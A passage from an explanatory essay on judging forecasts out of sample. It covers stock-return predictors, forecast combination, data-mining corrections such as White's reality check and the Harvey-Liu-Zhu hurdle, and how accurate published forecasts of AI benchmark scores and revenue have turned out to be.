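| Treasury-bill rate | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5.54 | 7.47 |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 2.26 |
| Corporate minus government bond yield | −0.19 | −0.19 | −3.81 | −3.81 |
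| Shares as a portion of new issues | 0.34 | 0.50 | −4.27 | −2.38 |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36 | 0.27 | −7.75 | −1.48 |

The rules turned the monthly results positive for the dividend-price ratio, the long-term bond yield and the consumption variables, and the annual results positive for book-to-market and the long-term bond yield. They did not improve the results for the gap between corporate and government bond yields, and some of the best predictors did well without them.

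Other choices could matter more. Campbell and Thompson's annual figure for the dividend-price ratio was 5.53% without any rules, while Welch and Goyal's was −2.06%. Campbell and Thompson forecast simple returns instead of log returns, started in 1927, and used overlapping twelve-month periods.

Welch and Goyal agreed that an investor could reasonably cut off negative forecasts at zero. But in their monthly data, the dividend yield's forecasts were negative in 54% of months, so the rule replaced the regression most of the time. With the rules applied, seven of the eleven predictors that were significant in-sample still had a negative out-of-sample R². The other four had a negative out-of-sample R² over the last thirty years of the data, as did the gap between long- and short-term interest rates, which was nearly significant.

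Campbell and Thompson's more ambitious idea was to take the coefficients from theory. If dividends grow at a steady rate, the expected return is the dividend yield plus that growth rate. If new investment also earns the return that investors require, the expected return equals the earnings yield, so shares earning 5% of their price should return 5% after inflation. Using the earnings yield as the forecast fixes the intercept at zero and the slope at one, so there are no coefficients to estimate.

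Using theory to constrain the coefficients raised the annual out-of-sample R² of the ten-year earnings ratio from −8.86% to 1.33% for 1980 to 2005, the hardest period. This is good evidence that poor coefficients, rather than a useless ratio, caused much of the failure. The dividend-price ratio improved only from −16.19% to −7.98%. It omits stock buybacks, which companies were increasingly using to pay shareholders. Campbell and Thompson explain that even a slightly wrong theory can improve forecasts if it removes more estimation error than it adds bias.

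### What a small R² is worth

A monthly R² of 0.43% sounds negligible, but monthly returns are so noisy that a small amount of information can be useful. Campbell and Thompson compare it with the square of the market's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. For small values:

proportional gain in average excess return ≈ R² ÷ Sharpe ratio²

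The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and its square was about 1.2%. A forecast with an R² of 0.43% could therefore raise an investor's average excess return by 0.43 ÷ 1.2, or about 36%, if the investor held more shares when the forecast was high and fewer when it was low. For an investor with moderate risk aversion, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

Part of the gain compensates investors for taking more risk. After adjusting for this and limiting borrowing and short selling, Campbell and Thompson found that annual forecasts from the ten-year earnings ratio with fixed coefficients were worth between 0.44% and 1.42% a year, before trading costs, in the three periods they tested.

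Welch and Goyal found that such gains could appear even when a predictor's forecasts were less accurate than the average. Some strategies gained simply because they held a lot of shares during a century when shares did well. When Welch and Goyal assumed a more cautious investor, the gain from following companies' share issues fell from about 0.14% to 0.09% a month. An investor using the dividend-price ratio lost about 0.10% a month even with the original assumptions.

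Campbell and Thompson point out that a high R² in a forecast of stock returns would probably be spurious, because investors could make so much money from a forecast that accurate.

### Averaging weak forecasts

*Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, 2010) accepted that single predictors were unreliable and suggested averaging their forecasts. Unlike Welch and Goyal's regression on all the variables together, this method fits a separate small regression for each predictor and doesn't require guessing which predictor will work next.

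Here is an invented example, in which predictor A works in the first year and predictor B in the second.

| | Actual premium | Historical average | Predictor A | Predictor B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 6% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Year 2 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Sum of squared errors | | 32 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

Each predictor alone does worse than the historical average, with an out-of-sample R² of about −0.13. Averaging their forecasts raises the R² to 0.44. Each year, one forecast misses by 6 points and the other is exactly right, so the average misses by 3, and its total squared error is half that of either predictor alone.

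This depends on the predictors making different mistakes. If N forecasts have the same mean squared error, and their errors average zero and have correlation c with one another, then:

error of the average = error of one forecast × [c + (1 − c)/N]

With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 45% of the squared error. With a correlation of 0.9 it removes only 9%.

Rapach and colleagues reported that combining forecasts consistently beat the historical average, by enough to matter to investors. But Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, found no evidence that combinations had worked in recent decades. An important reason was that the individual forecasts' errors had become more correlated, and averaging can do little when predictors fail at the same time.

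### Models with more coefficients than data

Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou (2024) argued for much larger models. Nobody knows the true relation between the predictors and returns, and it probably isn't linear, so a small regression may miss most of it. They proposed generating a huge number of nonlinear variables from the usual predictors and using them all in the model.

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows their procedure with 600 variables and only 12 months of data:

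1. Give each predictor a random weight and add up the results.
2. Take the sine and cosine of the sum, which makes two new variables. Repeat this with new weights until there are 600.
3. Fit the last 12 monthly returns to all 600 variables, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Use the result to decide how much to invest in the market next month, averaging over several hundred sets of random weights.

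With 600 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many solutions would fit the past perfectly. The penalty favors small coefficients, which keeps the forecasts from becoming extreme. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* reports that the benefits of complexity run out at about 10 variables per observation in theory and 50 in practice.

A good score from such a model is hard to interpret. Its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns it was fitted to, with weights that depend on how closely each month's predictors resemble their current values. The predictors change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. Stefan Nagel argued in 2025 that the model therefore mostly follows recent returns, a strategy known as momentum. If he is right, a simple momentum rule would be a better baseline than the historical average, and the model's success would be weak evidence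 that dividends or interest rates predict returns.

Researchers also disagree about whether to include an intercept. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) includes one, whereas Kelly and colleagues left it out. The penalty pulls forecasts toward zero in a model without an intercept, but toward the average past return in a model with an unpenalized one. Since the equity premium has usually been positive, the two models start from quite different forecasts.

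Some of the theory also assumes away the instability that Welch and Goyal emphasized. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) treats each month as an independent draw from a fixed relation between predictors and returns. That is a reasonable way to study how much a model can learn from limited data, but it can't explain why a predictor would work for fifty years and then fail.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) revisits the question of power, using up to 20,000 variables. It tries to infer a minimum for how predictable returns really are, allowing for what the model could not learn from the available data. A positive minimum would be evidence that a relation exists, even if nobody could yet use it to forecast.

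### How to read a failure

The two sides disagree less than they might seem to. Cochrane wrote that both views were right "if correctly interpreted", because returns could be predictable in principle even if investors had too little data to profit from predicting them. Welch and Goyal agreed that out-of-sample performance should not be the main test of a predictor. They saw it as an additional check for a regression that already works in-sample.

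The defenders have shown that a negative out-of-sample R² is weak evidence against a predictor unless we know how often a real predictor would produce one. The dividend yield would produce one most of the time even if it were a real predictor. Welch and Goyal have shown that investors could not have relied on these regressions, whatever the reason for the failures, and that a lack of data does not easily explain why so many regressions got worse as data accumulated. The most likely explanation is that some of the relations were real but changed over time, though bad luck is hard to rule out for any one predictor.

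Low statistical power would be a less plausible explanation for a failed forecast of AI progress than for a failed stock-market predictor. The longest time horizon METR measured doubled about ten times between 2019 and early 2025. That change is very large compared with the year-to-year noise, so even a short record gives a fairly good estimate of the past slope. If a forecast based on that slope missed by a lot, a change in the trend would be a more likely cause than a poor estimate of the slope.

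## How accurate have forecasts of AI benchmark scores been?

Forecasters have published predictions of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, and some can now be checked because their target dates have passed. Unlike backtests, these forecasts can't use information from after they were made, but there are very few of them.

### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and early results, and Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

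Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so this group was probably more likely than others to overestimate progress.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
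|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real issues in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the system starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution, so a system can score above 1.)

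The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench.

The simplest baseline is a forecast of "no change". On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 55%, this baseline missed by 25.9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7.1. Applying the formula for out-of-sample R² to this one result gives 1 − 7.1²/25.9², or 0.92. On Cybench the baseline missed by 47 points and the median by 20, which gives 0.82. Even a tenth of these values would be a very good result in forecasting stock returns. But the best score so far on a fixed benchmark cannot fall, so "no change" is the lowest forecast that could come true and is easy to beat.

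Some of the starting scores were also out of date. In December 2024, with the survey still open, OpenAI announced o3, a model with a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. AI Digest did not count the first figure because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts, though other systems had raised the countable record to 62% by the end of the month. On Cybench, the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's earlier o1 model at 45%, which AI Digest did not know when it gave respondents the figure of 35%. These corrections make the baseline harder to beat:

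| Benchmark | Score assumed for "no change" | Baseline's miss | Median's miss | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (as first given) | 25.9 | 7.1 | 0.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% (end of December) | 18.9 | 7.1 | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (o3, not counted) | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0.40 |
| Cybench | 35% (as first given) | 47 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Cybench | 45% (o1) | 37 | 20 | 0.71 |

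The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 was announced, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. o3 passed the earlier group's median within weeks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked respondents answered before the announcement and 275 after it. A different mix of the two groups would have changed the overall median.

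Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations for their forecasts. On Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend and just thought the tasks sounded hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were working hard to improve on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

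Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70% of these ranges contained it, and on SWE-bench Verified 87% did. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but it is based on only five results, one for each benchmark. The 130 or so people who gave a range for Cybench were all forecasting the same number, so their ranges are much closer to one test of calibration than to 130.

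Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. Part of the problem was again a stale starting figure. AI Digest had given $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the stale figure explains less than half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025.

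Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, while their revenue forecasts were much too low.

### A statistical forecast of the same benchmarks

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used a formula to predict January 2026 scores on three of the same benchmarks. The timing allows a direct comparison between a fitted trend and a crowd's judgement.

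Their method starts from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. The forecast then takes two steps:

rating = a × release date + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

Pimpale and colleagues first fit a straight line to the ratings of models that set a record when they came out. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%. To forecast January 2026, they extended the line to that date and read the score off the curve.

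They chose this method after backtesting six versions on 38 models and six other benchmarks, mostly collections of questions rather than long tasks. The backtest divided the models into four groups by release date and used an expanding window. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
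|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General factor from other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The version with the general factor did best, but it needs scores that developers often don't publish, so Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up. The numbers look rather noisy, since adding the Elo rating improved forecasts that started from release dates but made those that started from computing power much worse. Only record-setting models counted toward the error, and some test windows were as short as two months, so Pimpale and colleagues had little evidence about how the method would do over a year.

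They also had to decide how much help the models would get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple setup and 62% in the best public one, which gave the model more tools, more computing time and instructions suited to the benchmark. They therefore made a low forecast for simple setups and a high forecast for the best published results. The high forecasts are the ones to compare with the survey. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench because they had only results from setups without much tuning.

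| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest survey | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the formula and the crowd gave nearly the same forecasts and made nearly the same errors, though the formula's were slightly smaller both times. This suggests that the crowd's judgement added little to a fitted trend on these benchmarks, but it added a lot on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too conservative. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 by the end of 2025, though results were available for only five of the seven tasks. That was about a year earlier than they expected but within their interval, which was wide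 enough to include almost any outcome.

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench together, the typical forecast error was about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Some increase is to be expected over a longer period and on different benchmarks. The increase is far less severe than the book-to-market ratio's collapse as a predictor of stock returns, but Welch and Goyal needed decades of data to see that collapse, and we have only two benchmark results from one year.

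### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

The best-known forecasting error was on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group helped create the benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and to pass 50% only in 2025. The best score by 30 June 2022 was 50.3%.

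Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the results for all four benchmarks in the contest. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, forecasters predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognizing actions in video, and slower on recognizing images altered to fool the system. The results for MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the predicted distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. It doesn't explain the MATH miss, because the forecaster Eli Lifland published his own MATH prediction, apparently without running into the limit, and was even further off. Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it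 was pointless because no model would come close to solving it.

The MATH result depended heavily on one date. Google's Minerva model set a new record on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%, according to Steinhardt. If the forecast had been for one day earlier, its 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and worse than "no change". For the actual date, it was 37.6 points too low but still beat "no change", with an out-of-sample R² of about 0.25. The forecasters clearly underestimated progress, but the size and even the direction of a single error can depend on when a company publishes its results.

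Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. By the start of 2025, the best MATH score was 94.8%, the result recorded for the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

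The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger forecasting tournament, on threats to humanity, between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), scored the 38 questions with outcomes by mid-2025. Four were about AI performance, and the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

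| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on all four AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters' forecasts were lower each time. Over all 38 questions, though, experts answering questions in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters, so the gap seems specific to AI. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

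The institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is the closest comparison in this literature to Welch and Goyal's test. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, for much the same reason that combining weak forecasts of stock returns can help, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many concerned rare events or quantities that hardly move, for which "no change" is a strong rule, though it would have been very inaccurate for MATH. The failure to beat a trend line is probably more relevant to benchmarks, because the survey and Pimpale and colleagues' formula also had such similar results on SWE-bench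 Verified and Cybench.

### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra has published several rounds of forecasts and later scored them. She came third in the AI Digest survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she had submitted that forecast a week before o3. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low. She noted that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI is.

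For the end of 2026, she mostly extended trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 in January and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for December was 169. Her median for METR's longest time horizon was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend.

Cotra gave up on her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon within two months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when she made the forecast. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take the estimate literally. She put more weight on the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. With ten months still to go, she no longer found it plausible that AI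 systems would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

So far, this is a forecaster's change of mind, not a result. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable, so there may never be a precise outcome to compare with either number. Her change of mind is still informative. Her benchmark forecasts had just turned out too high, and she deliberately went above the trend this time, yet within weeks she thought she was far too low.

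Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, in five pairs. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and each harder one about 20%. In August, in another post on Planned Obsolescence, she judged where they stood:

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
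| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

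If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August, about three-fifths of the way through the period, it could do roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Her impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. The count fits that impression but is weak evidence for it, since changing one or two borderline verdicts would alter the result. She judged the tasks herself, with help from AI models, and whether a visual novel is passable is a matter of taste. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

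### Do the errors lean one way?

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low, and the later ones are mixed. Some overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 that many readers considered extreme, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The 65% figure is an average that gives each category equal weight, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. Revenue again ran slightly ahead of the forecast.

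An earlier review of 64 AI forecasting questions whose answers were known by July 2021 found a slight tendency to predict faster progress than occurred, though Open Philanthropy (2023) describes this evidence as weak and inconclusive. The large underestimates of MATH and MMLU scores came within the following year.

The underestimates have been larger than the overestimates, partly because a record score cannot fall below its current level or rise above 100%. In 2021 the MATH record was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. When the record is already near 100%, a forecast can be only slightly too low. The number of errors in each direction is therefore better evidence of bias than their size.

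Even that small number overstates the amount of independent evidence. The survey, the formula and the scenario all overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, but they were forecasting the same models on the same benchmark, so their errors count as one. The survey's five benchmarks also overlap, since a better general model raises scores on all of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (a guess, for illustration), the same arithmetic that limits the gain from averaging correlated forecasts implies that the five benchmarks provide about as much evidence about a common bias as 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, the figure would stay below 2 however many benchmarks the survey included.

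Forecasts of AI benchmark scores were clearly too low for the year to June 2022, while the best forecasters were about right for the year to June 2023. Forecasts were again clearly too low over the tournament's two to three years, which overlap with both the year to June 2023 and 2025. Results were mixed in 2025, and forecasts look too low so far in 2026. These five periods are enough to reject the idea that people who forecast benchmarks habitually exaggerate, but they only weakly support the opposite rule, that one should always expect more than the forecasters do. Applying that rule to SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have made the forecast worse.

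More forecasting rounds would fix this, but adding benchmarks would not. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with organizers tracking each forecaster's accuracy. Even annual rounds, starting from 2022, would not match the fifty-nine annual forecasts in the expanding-window test of the equity premium until 2080.

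## How does searching among many predictors produce false ones?

Few AI forecasts have outcomes yet, so analysts mostly choose between models by how well each one fits the past. The more predictors or model forms they try, the more likely one is to fit by luck, a problem economists call data mining.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 predictors at the 5% level, and all 20 are useless. Each has a 95% chance of looking as useless as it is. If they are independent of one another, then:

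chance that at least one looks significant = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

The chance is 23% with five predictors and more than 99% with 100.

Correlation between the predictors lowers these figures. If the 20 were two predictors with ten near-identical versions of each, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 1 − 0.95², or 10%. But a single fluke would make ten predictors look significant at once, and a reader might mistake their agreement for confirmation. The dividend, earnings and book-to-market ratios in Welch and Goyal's tests were correlated because they all depend on share prices.

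The problem is worse when trials go unreported. If the researcher publishes only the predictor that worked, readers see a single test with a 5% risk of error and can't know that the real risk was 64%. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if twenty researchers test one predictor each and those who find nothing don't write it up.

The best protection is to test predictors again on later data. A useless predictor that passes the first test has only a 5% chance of passing again on new data, so the chance that any of the 20 passes both tests is about 5%. But collecting enough new data can take years, so statisticians have also looked for corrections they can apply immediately.

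### White's reality check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the problem to a newsletter swindle. Each week, the publisher tells half of the people on a list that the market will rise the next week and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who received the correct forecast. After ten weeks, ten people from an initial list of 10,240 will have received ten correct forecasts in a row.

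White's test estimates how often the best of many useless models would do as well as the best one actually did:

1. For each model and each date, subtract the model's squared error from the baseline's. The average over all dates is the model's lead.
2. Find the largest lead among all the models.
3. Create an artificial history by drawing dates at random from the test period, in short runs so that links between neighboring days survive. Use the same dates for every model, which preserves the correlations between their forecasts.
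4. Calculate each model's lead in the artificial history and subtract its real lead. This simulates a world in which no model is truly better than the baseline.
5. Record the largest result, then repeat steps 3 to 5 several hundred times.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result exceeds the real one from step 2. Searching more models also raises the largest result in the artificial histories, so the test automatically corrects for the search.

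White tried this on three years of daily S&P 500 returns, from June 1991 to May 1994. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, such as recent trends and moving averages, and built a model from every possible set of three, 3,654 models in all. The baseline forecast was the average past return.

| Measure | Best model | Baseline | p-value ignoring the search | Reality-check p-value |
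|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with the direction right | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |
| Typical error in the daily return | 0.637% | 0.641% | 0.107 | 0.367 |

If all 3,654 models were useless, the best of them would still have about a one-in-five chance of predicting direction as well as the actual best model did. Someone who saw only that model's result would think it almost certainly worked.

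If the models had been independent, about 13 would have looked that good by chance (3,654 × 0.0036), so finding one would have been unsurprising. The reality check puts the probability of finding one by chance at only 20% because many models shared indicators and made similar forecasts. About 63 independent models would give the same probability, so the search was much less extensive than the number of models suggests.

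The method needs results from every model that anyone tried. White showed that researchers could share a few running totals instead of their full records, so that a later search could account for earlier ones. For most published research, though, nobody kept a record of the models that failed.

### A higher hurdle for significance

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, looked for a correction that readers could apply without such a record. Unlike Welch and Goyal's predictors, which concern the market as a whole, the variables in this paper are meant to explain why some stocks earn more than others. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 of them in 313 articles and thought that researchers had tried many more without publishing the results.

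They illustrate the standard corrections with ten hypothetical tests, whose t-statistics range from 1.99 to 5.34. Each test is significant at the 5% level when judged alone.

| Correction | Rule | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | p-value below 5% | 10 |
| Bonferroni | p-value below 5% ÷ 10 | 3 |
| Holm | Smallest p-value below 5% ÷ 10, the next below 5% ÷ 9, and so on until one fails | 4 |
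| Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli | A limit that rises with each p-value's rank, from 0.17% to 1.71% | 6 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The last method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass, which suits cases with hundreds of tests where a few mistakes are tolerable.

With 316 tests, Bonferroni's rule would require a t-statistic of about 3.8. Harvey and colleagues consider that rule too strict. After allowing for correlated and missing tests, they recommend a threshold of 3.0 instead of the usual 2, which lowers the acceptable p-value from about 5% to 0.3%. They would accept a somewhat lower t-statistic for a variable derived from theory, because theory leaves less room for searching, but they think 2 is too low for any new variable.

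Harvey and colleagues suggest also applying such corrections to Welch and Goyal's predictors. Of the five that survived the later update, only the investment-capital ratio clears the 3.0 hurdle, though accruals come very close. Clearing it doesn't guarantee that a predictor will work out of sample, since Atanasov, Møller and Priestley's predictor cleared it and still failed.

### Chance or traders?

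McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the luck in predictors' early results from the effect of investors trading on those predictors. They took 97 predictors from 80 published studies, each supposed to identify stocks that would do better than others. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

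The average return was 0.582% a month in the data the original researchers used. It was 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, a period that averaged almost five years, and 58% lower after publication.

Any part of the original return that was due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not the result has been published. Traders mostly respond after publication, but some may have seen the research early. The 26% fall before publication is therefore an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, and the further fall of 32 percentage points is a lower limit on the effect of publication.

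Other evidence supports the explanation that traders reduced the returns. After a predictor was published, trading increased in the stocks it picked out, as did bets against the stocks it ranked lowest. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on stocks that were risky or expensive to trade, where traders would find it hardest to remove the profit. Markets were changing over the same decades, but McLean and Pontiff still found a 53% fall in returns after removing effects shared by all the predictors in the same month.

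The estimate for luck is less certain. Returns barely fell in the first twelve months after the original data ended, which is odd if luck had inflated them, though a single year is noisy. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the 26% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 46%. Traders also may not respond in every market. Jacobs and Müller (2017), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 231 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. Traders may concentrate on American stocks, but researchers also did most of their searching in American data, so luck could explain some of the difference.

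Chen and Zimmermann think data mining is a minor problem for this kind of predictor, accounting for 10% to 15% of the original returns. They reproduced 207 published predictors and found that 74 had t-statistics above 4. A researcher would have to test about 16,000 useless predictors to find one with a t-statistic that high by chance, and it's hard to believe that economists tested enough useless predictors to find 74.

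*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) gives a simple argument for the same conclusion. If every predictor tested were useless, 5% would look significant. In one experiment, a computer generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts without theory, and 33% of them looked significant. So at most 5 of every 33 significant results, or 15%, could be false. Researchers who use theory should do at least as well as a blind search. More cautious figures from three such experiments give a limit of 25%, so at least three-quarters of the published findings would be true.

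Harvey and colleagues concluded that most findings in financial economics were probably false. Chen replies that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply that only 9% of the significant findings are false, and that they reached their conclusion by treating "insignificant" as "false". The objection is fair, because a variable with a t-statistic of 2.5 fails a hurdle of 3.0 but may well be real. A finding can also be true of the original data but useless now, and Chen cites other work in which published strategies stopped being profitable after trading costs.

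These reassuring results don't apply to forecasts of the whole market. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that the bias there is much larger, although they based this on only two big studies. Each month, researchers can test a predictor of individual stocks on thousands of returns, but a predictor of the whole market on only one. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since there is only one history of AI progress.

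### Choices in fitting an AI trend

The most common predictor in AI forecasting is the date, so forecasters don't usually search through thousands of predictors. But they still choose a benchmark, a start date, which systems to include, a curve and a success rate. With three reasonable options for each, they could make 243 forecasts. Most would be closely correlated, but an analyst who expects fast progress could easily settle on one that shows it without realizing they had searched.

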